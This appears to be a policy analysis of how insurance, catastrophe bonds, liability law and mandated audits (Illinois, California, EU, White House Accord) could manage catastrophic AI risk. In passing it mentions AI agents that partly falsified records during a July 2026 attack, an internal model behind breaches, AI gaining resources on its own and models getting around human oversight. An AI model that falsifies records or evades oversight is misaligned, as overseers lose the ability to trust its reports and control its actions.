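The developer would issue the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds the investors' money as collateral in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster occurred, the vehicle would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that money. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended. Because the money would be set aside in advance, compensation for victims would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

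Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger:

- Court-awarded damages. A judge or jury decides, which is accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Payment is quick, but the event may be a poor sign of real harm.
- Total AI losses across the industry. Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible, but one developer's carelessness then costs it less.

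They suggest that an early bond might combine the first two. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it. Somebody would still have to verify the event. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a bond triggered by unauthorized access might have moved its whole collateral into escrow, while one triggered by damages would have waited for a lawsuit. The verifier would have had to work from records that some agents had partly falsified.

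Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top for taking an uncertain risk, which makes the coupon 10 to 14 per cent. They think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. That $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral, enough to cover at most 0.5 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. The market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

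If each disaster used up the whole bond, an expected loss of 2 per cent a year would mean that investors lost everything about once in 50 years. Either Reti and Weil think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than 0.1 per cent a year, or the bond would also cover much smaller disasters.

The coupon is meant to encourage developers to improve their safety practices. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would score those practices, using work by evaluators such as METR and Apollo, and a worse score would raise the developer's coupon. Developers would have to disclose more about their risks and accept outside audits before investors would buy.

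The pressure would be slight at first. A developer with $100 million of collateral would save $4 million a year by cutting its coupon from 14 to 10 per cent. That would pay for an audit at AAL-2, so the bond could create some demand for deeper checks. But the saving equals about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which gives a developer little reason to delay a model. With $1 billion of collateral per developer, the saving would be $40 million a year.

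Reti and Weil suggest that a standards authority or an industry consortium run the index, but a consortium of developers would be setting its own members' prices. Investors would rely heavily on the score because they are less able than an insurer to inspect a laboratory or demand changes.

Reti and Weil acknowledge that investors in AI bonds, unlike those in hurricane bonds, could lose on the bonds and their shares at once, because an AI disaster would probably also bring down the price of AI shares. Some might protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. If nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, Reti and Weil would take that as a sign that the risk is greater than developers or regulators assume. It could also mean that investors distrusted the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

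They expect the index to make even extinction less likely, because it would reward better safety in general. That is possible, but the bond itself puts no price on extinction. No payout can compensate people who are dead, and the courts and financial markets needed to deliver one might not survive. An investor who would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in the end of civilization has no financial reason to treat them differently. Insurance can help with the most extreme outcomes only through precautions that also prevent smaller disasters.

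### GovAI's eight-part system

Bonds and backstops do not improve the evidence underwriters use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also from the research centre GovAI, proposes that insurers, brokers, developers and researchers build the evidence that is missing. The report divides this work into eight parts.

| Part | Use to an insurer |
|---|---|
| Incident data collection | Shows how often systems fail and what the failures cost |
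| Catastrophe modelling | Estimates large losses, including those that many clients would share |
| Standards | Give insurers a common measure of a safe system |
| Contract design | Settles in advance which losses a policy covers |
| Risk selection | Separates clients worth insuring from those to refuse |
| Pricing | Ties the premium to the risk |
| Monitoring | Detects changes while the policy is in force |
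| Claims management | Establishes what happened and who should receive payment |

Two of the report's models are Underwriters Laboratories, which began by testing electrical equipment for fire insurers, and the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn what had injured patients. In both cases insurers' experience led to safer practice, but that experience came from many fires and many injured patients. Insurance for AI catastrophes would need to improve safety before comparable losses had accumulated.

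Some parts of these proposals had precedents or early versions by 2026. AIUC-1 supplied a standard and quarterly monitoring for agents. CSIS and the July report both propose that insurers declare whether each policy covers AI, as Lloyd's required for cyber risk from 2019. CSIS also proposes a national incident database modelled on the one to which American pilots report near misses. Companies would report routine failures anonymously, with some protection from enforcement, while the law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

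Catastrophe modelling cannot rely on past incidents in this way. Carpenter and colleagues suggest copying a yearly exercise from the terrorism programme, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, led to estimated losses of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and running the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

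Insurers would learn from an AI version of the exercise which of their clients could suffer losses together, but not how likely the disaster was, because they would take the scenario as given. Carpenter and his co-authors expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The exercise could calm exaggerated fears about the size of a loss, but hardly about its probability.

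The July report argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Even $1 billion would be 20 times the highest limit in the specialist policies of 2026. But the report also says that AI is becoming harder to insure, because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability and businesses depend on a few models. Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent, since that market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. Competing insurers would have to share data much sooner for AI cover.

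The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialized market would develop much as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary failures, but insurers who rely on claims to learn about risk would learn little about catastrophes.

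The target of billions by 2030 is for AI agents used in business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats catastrophic risk from frontier AI as a separate category, "AI CAT", which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control. It suggests special arrangements for these risks, possibly including an insurer jointly owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, new liability rules and government backstops. Even if business cover succeeded, most of the catastrophic risk would therefore remain uninsured.

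### When an insurer makes its client safer

Cristian Trout, the July report's first author, had already argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) that insurance reduces harm in dangerous industries only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. The insurer can adjust premiums and conditions, leave the client with part of each loss, reject a claim when the client broke the terms, fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Higher coverage limits increase the client's temptation to be careless, but they also give the insurer more reason to take these measures.

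An insurer can improve a company's decisions only if something is distorting them already. Trout lists several possible distortions:

- The company may be judgment-proof.
- Competition may discourage safety research, because the company pays for it in advance and its rivals can copy the results.
- A seller may know more about a product's dangers than its customers do.
- Companies may each do what suits them and together produce a result that suits none of them.
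- A company close to failure may take risks to survive.
- Executives may expect the government to rescue them, which economists call charity hazard.
- Founders may be overconfident, or underestimate dangers that they have never seen.

Trout sees the most potential for insurers in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. When a product harms its own buyers, they can stop buying it, so the market already puts some pressure on the seller. Many of the failures that AI insurers covered in 2026 hurt the customer or the customer's own clients, and by Trout's reasoning insurance adds least in those cases.

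Frontier AI has many of the distortions Trout lists. Developers are in a race for market share that he considers existential for them, and an accident at one company comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the reputation of all. Insurers could therefore help a lot, but whether they do depends on the kind of risk, the client, the insurer and the structure of the market. Trout considers how often losses occur, how predictable they are and how quickly the risk changes. A rare catastrophe from a fast-changing technology looks difficult on all three counts. He concludes that insurers are unlikely to make the industry much safer unless the government intervenes.

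Trout recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialized mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Developers could not satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, which OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly considered. Trout thinks a broad, permissive mandate would be worse because developers could buy minimal cover for routine losses from whichever insurer scrutinized them least.

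A single mutual would avoid that kind of competition and would have more reason to inspect its members than a private insurer with a small layer. If one member halved its 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a mutual that covered $20 billion would save an expected $10 million a year, while a private insurer with a $500 million layer would save $250,000. The mutual could therefore afford even an AAL-3 audit of that member.

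Shipowners have insured one another through Protection and Indemnity clubs since 1855, and these clubs inspired Afroze's proposal on AI agents. A shipping club has many members, however, so no single shipowner can easily dominate it. In a club of five AI developers, each would have great influence over the rules, and all might prefer lenient ones. They might also refuse to show their models to competitors. Independent inspectors would help with both problems, provided that members could not dismiss them for harsh reports.

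Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a larger insurance market, although AIUC did not fund the research. His recommendation does not obviously favour his employer, because a mutual owned by developers would compete with commercial insurers.

### Why developers would need a law

Companies buy liability insurance because they fear having to pay for harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Families of people killed in a pathogen attack would have a harder case, because in an ordinary negligence claim they would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care and that this had caused the deaths.

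Under a negligence standard, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, and its liability insurer would usually have no damages to pay. Courts might also struggle to define reasonable care for a technology that its makers do not fully understand. LawAI warns that the negligence standard may be inadequate for the most significant AI risks. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the institute also argues that the case for liability is especially strong when the victims are outsiders, because they had no chance to negotiate a contract with the developer.

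The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their AI models caused, so victims would not have to prove fault. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each had caused. The bill's findings compare frontier AI to activities that common law treats as abnormally dangerous, where reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger.

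Strict liability would give developers more reason to buy insurance, but sharing that liability among several companies would make the insurance harder to price. An insurer that had inspected one developer might have to pay because another company had carelessly modified that developer's model and then gone bankrupt. Trout thinks insurers do more good when the law also directs all claims to one company, because the insurer then knows which company to monitor.

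*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares conventional liability with two alternatives. Lawmakers could grant companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, or set up a fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. Immunity might encourage audits, but it would remove the liability that gives developers a reason to buy insurance. A fund would pay more victims, but it would deter carelessness only if careless companies paid more into it.

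Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. In passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety, so regulation is needed as well. Anthropic had similarly opposed treating compliance as immunity, or even as a presumption against liability, in its June framework for federal law (2026).

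This position preserves the liability that insurance depends on, but falls short of what the Future of Life Institute wants. If Anthropic took reasonable care and its model still helped cause a catastrophe, victims would have no claim against it under the rule that Amodei supports. His five principles for legislation cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and two ways of slowing development, but not compulsory insurance.

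An insurance requirement can be very effective when a company cannot operate without coverage. Oil tankers must carry liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. A law that made insurance a condition of training or releasing a frontier model would give insurers similar power over developers.

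The proposals need such a law to different degrees. Developers could issue catastrophe bonds voluntarily, though Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make them a condition of a licence. Developers could form an industry pool by contract, but a company that considered itself safer than the others would have a reason to stay out. A government backstop requires legislation. Only the business cover in the eight-part system could grow mainly through customer demand, because customers can refuse to buy an uninsured agent.

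### Buyers, bills and pilots by December 2026

Business cover for AI agents already had buyers, such as ElevenLabs, but for ordinary failures. The larger designs remained on paper:

| Design | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Layered government backstop | A recommendation to Congress, which CSIS wanted lawmakers to delay until they had better data |
| Catastrophe bonds | A published design with no named issuer or investor |
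| Separate catastrophic cover ("AI CAT") | A list of possible arrangements |
| Compulsory cover through a mutual | A policy proposal in Trout's paper |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm | A model bill for legislators to introduce |

China had gone further with public support for AI insurance. According to CSIS, the government was building a national risk-reserve system backed by state-controlled insurers and provincial pilots. It was meant to help Chinese companies adopt AI without carrying all the remaining risk, so it was closer to industrial policy than to a check on dangerous models.

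## Audits required by law or agreed by the companies

A 2026 Illinois law requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check how they manage catastrophic risk. Customers and insurers had never demanded such audits. California passed two laws about the auditors, and six technology companies promised President Trump that they would voluntarily bring in outsiders. Laws and pledges are not market demand, but the resulting audits could still give insurers, buyers and shareholders evidence that they would not have paid for themselves.

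### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audit for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and whose corporate group had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that trains a powerful model but sells little, as Safe Superintelligence might, would not have to be audited, however dangerous its model was.

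The Act defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does. Birch, the hypothetical developer whose risk register has no entry on biology, could not omit the subject under the Act.

Each covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another schedule it sets in writing, the developer sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

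The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties. The lead auditor signs a report, which must explain any material departure, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and state whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their job.

Suppose Alder's framework says that biologists will attack its safeguards before each release and that the chief executive will see their results. The auditor can establish whether both things happened. If the biologists got past the safeguards in an afternoon and the chief executive released the model anyway, Alder violated its framework if the framework forbids release in that case, but may not have if it leaves the decision to the chief executive. The Act does not require the auditor to attack the safeguards or to judge whether Alder's thresholds are sensible. It therefore shares a weakness with ISO/IEC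 42001, although the law rather than the company sets the subject.

Such an audit would at least have covered the internal model that OpenAI said was mainly responsible for the July 2026 breaches. It is much less certain that auditors visiting once a year would have found a badly configured evaluation.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the text does not mention querying the models or interviewing staff. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking.

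The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks the framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A moderately deep audit is estimated to cost at least that much, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to comply. The embarrassment of being the only company without a report is probably a stronger incentive.

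### California's verification bodies and registered auditors

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants must prove about their staff, methods and independence, and what would be grounds for revoking the designation, such as misleading the state or poor cybersecurity. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each organization must then report yearly on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any developer.

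Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An audit does give a developer some help in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer was audited under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier draft would have created a legal presumption that could protect developers in lawsuits over certified models. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. It would also have weakened the liability that makes developers buy insurance. The enacted version offers developers little, so it avoids both problems.

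AB 1405 regulates a wider group. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. Auditors may not review their own work. AIUC helps clients close gaps before testing their agents, and would have to change that practice if it sold covered audits.

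Legislators also softened the bill. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could be lenient in the hope of an offer soon after it ends.

Neither California law mentions catastrophic risk or the internal use of models. AB 1405 could still apply to an audit of a developer's safety framework under SB 53, since following that framework is a matter of state law. But neither SB 53 nor AB 1405 requires such an audit, so California will register auditors without requiring frontier audits. Illinois does require audits, though it does not license the auditors.

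### Europe's requirement to test

Signatories to the European Union's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the code's systemic risks, which include weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Illinois does not require outside testing. Under the code, a developer can do without the evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one whose safety it has already established. It can also do without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

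The exception for a failed search could matter a lot as long as only a few hundred specialists do this work. It also gives a developer some incentive to set demanding terms and then report that no suitable auditor accepted them.

A company that breaks the code loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3 per cent of it would be about $2 billion. The Act is weaker on internal use because it applies mainly to models that reach the European market, so a research model that a company keeps for itself may fall outside it.

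### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord in which each company promised to put safety checks on its own models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of control:

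- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside, who assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three and sees that the company acts on them.

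The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The last item is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. The accord does not list nuclear and radiological weapons or loss of control in general, though its reference to alignment covers part of the latter. Because the controls apply during training, they should include models that no customer has used.

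The auditor's task is to say whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak filter operated as intended.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The quoted commitments also include no date for the first outside assessment, no requirement to publish it, and no penalty for missing it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". The signatories do say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

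| | Names catastrophic risk | Internal use | Outsider must test the model | What the public sees | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | No | Not mentioned | No | The state's criteria for auditors | Auditor loses its designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | Not mentioned | No | Registration details of auditors | Auditor loses its registration |
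| EU code of practice | Yes | Mainly models bound for the European market | Yes, with two exceptions | A summary in some cases | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Several risks | Yes, during training | Not specified | Not specified | None |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present all year could notice a stronger internal model, or a filter that staff loosened after the last test, while a yearly auditor might learn of either only from the records.

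The most concrete step by early December was Anthropic's September agreement with the consultancy Accenture to supply embedded evaluators. The closest precedent at OpenAI was METR and Redwood's three-week review of its monitoring system, which had ended a month before Altman's pledge. As far as public accounts showed, no evaluator working under either pledge had yet reported a finding that led the company to change a model. In November Amodei said he wanted the law to require embedded evaluators, so he presumably did not expect pledges alone to spread the practice.

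Working inside a company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent, because they depend on the staff they work with for access and may become reluctant to embarrass them. Accenture also has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products, which makes independence harder still. Illinois might not accept Accenture as an auditor of Anthropic for that reason, but the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership counts as one.

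### What insurers, buyers and shareholders could do with an audit

From 2028, every covered developer would have to produce a signed outside report on how it manages catastrophic risk, and all the reports would cover the same subjects. An insurer could start its underwriting with this report and ask for the unredacted version before quoting a price, and a bank could ask for the same version before signing a contract. Neither would have to pay for the audit, and cost was their main reason for not commissioning one.

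Insurers, customers and shareholders still need a reason to read an audit report. Insurance policy limits are so low that a report on biological safeguards would hardly affect a premium, and a bank that wants a reliable chatbot may not care about those safeguards. Shareholders seem more likely to use the report. According to the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026), AI-related securities class actions more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and many accuse companies of misdescribing their AI. If Alder told investors that its safeguards were excellent and its Illinois auditor then reported that staff had skipped the tests, the report would give the shareholders' lawyers much of the evidence they needed.

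Government purchasing could add more pressure. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed federal rules that include outside audits and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal presents a sequence of obligations as a list, and that the audits and the purchasing condition depend on earlier steps it doesn't state. The objection also applies to Illinois. An agency that bought only audited models would learn little from the audits until auditors agreed on what a competent audit involves.

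### Would an ignored warning cost directors their insurance?

David Sacks, the investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that insurers might deny a company's directors-and-officers cover if employees reported a safety issue internally. This insurance pays to defend and settle claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, so the threat of losing it would put executives' own money at risk.

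An internal warning does not normally cancel a directors' insurance policy. In April 2026, investors sued the online lender Upstart, claiming that its managers had known an AI lending model was badly calibrated. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) says that directors' insurance may pay for the defence in such suits and possibly for the liability. Shareholders who sue over a hidden problem nearly always allege that somebody inside knew, so cover that lapsed whenever somebody did know would be almost worthless to the people who buy it.

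The danger comes from what the company later tells its insurer. Suppose a researcher at Alder reports in March that users can get past the biological block. Alder renews its directors' insurance in June, and shareholders sue in October. These policies usually apply to claims made while they are in force, whenever the conduct took place, so the June policy would normally apply to the suit. When applying for it, Alder probably had to say whether anyone knew of circumstances that might lead to a claim, and how it tests its models.

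If Alder answered that it knew of no problem, the insurer could argue in October that the answer was false. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, discusses this risk in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Underwriters now ask for test results and descriptions of human oversight. An answer that becomes part of the policy can turn into a warranty, a promise that the insurer can use to deny a claim if the answer proves untrue. If Alder had disclosed the report instead, the insurer could have raised the price, excluded claims about that flaw or refused to renew.

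So Sacks has a point only if the company hides the warning. Even then, many policies protect directors who did not know the application was false, and most exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has made a final finding.

Fear of losing insurance cover may lead an executive to fix a flaw, but it could also work against safety by leading them to discourage staff from recording it. Illinois makes this harder by requiring large developers to give the employees responsible for these risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. The board committee in the White House Accord would receive similar reports. Directors would then find it hard to claim they didn't know about the dangers. According to National Law Review's *Rogue AI*, boards that failed to demand proper AI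 governance could face derivative claims, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf.

Insurers may withdraw before any of this has much effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that major carriers have sought approval to exclude every AI-related claim from directors' policies. Directors' insurance also usually excludes bodily injury, so the insurer would not pay for deaths in a pathogen attack. The insurance could still make a board more attentive to such an attack, because the share price would fall.

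### Who would audit, and how strictly

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start gave auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. METR and Apollo already have much of that expertise, but few staff. Accounting firms have the staff and know how to trace a decision through a company's records, which is most of what Illinois requires. These firms would have to hire or borrow people who can judge whether a test of biological capability was sound.

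California has made it easier for accountants to enter AI auditing. AB 1405 treats accountants who follow their profession's own rules as meeting its standards on independence and competence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The board has long dealt with conflicts of interest, but it presumably has no experience with pathogens.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry was premature because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, a less established source. The final law partly supports her point, since it requires auditors to follow recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Her objection is a good reason to write standards quickly but a weaker reason to have no registry, because unregistered auditors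 would face the same lack of standards without any oversight.

Auditors can't easily be independent in a market with so few clients. Illinois uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53, so Brookings' estimate that at most eight companies are covered should hold there too. A firm that did only these audits, and won all eight companies as equal clients, would still earn 12.5 per cent of its income from each, close to the usual limit in other professions. If it had only two equal clients, losing either would halve its income.

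A rough calculation shows how this could lead to leniency. Suppose an auditor expects $4 million in future fees from Alder, and a harsh but honest report would raise the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $2 million. Suppose also that a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed. If the scandal would lose a specialist auditor $10 million of other business, its expected loss from leniency is only $500,000, so it does better financially by being lenient. A large accounting firm that would lose $200 million has an expected loss of $10 million, so it does better by being honest.

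Large firms therefore look safer in theory, although Arthur Andersen had an enormous business to lose and still overlooked fraud at Enron. Partners who depend on one client may not weigh the risk to the whole firm. Raising the chance of discovery would help with both large and small auditors. In the example, the specialist would prefer honesty once that chance exceeded 20 per cent.

Illinois's published reports make a careless audit somewhat more likely to be noticed, because rival developers, researchers and former employees can compare what the auditor wrote with what they know. But the Act penalizes developers, not an auditor that signs a careless report. California can remove an auditor from its registry starting in 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin, and AB 1405 has the agency investigate when someone complains. After Enron, Congress went further by creating a board that regularly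 inspects the work of accounting firms that audit public companies.

DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and supervise the organizations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. A licensing body could compare audits across companies and withdraw the licence of an audit firm that kept missing problems. But under the federal draft, each developer would still hire its own auditor, so a firm known for harsh reports could keep its licence and have no clients.
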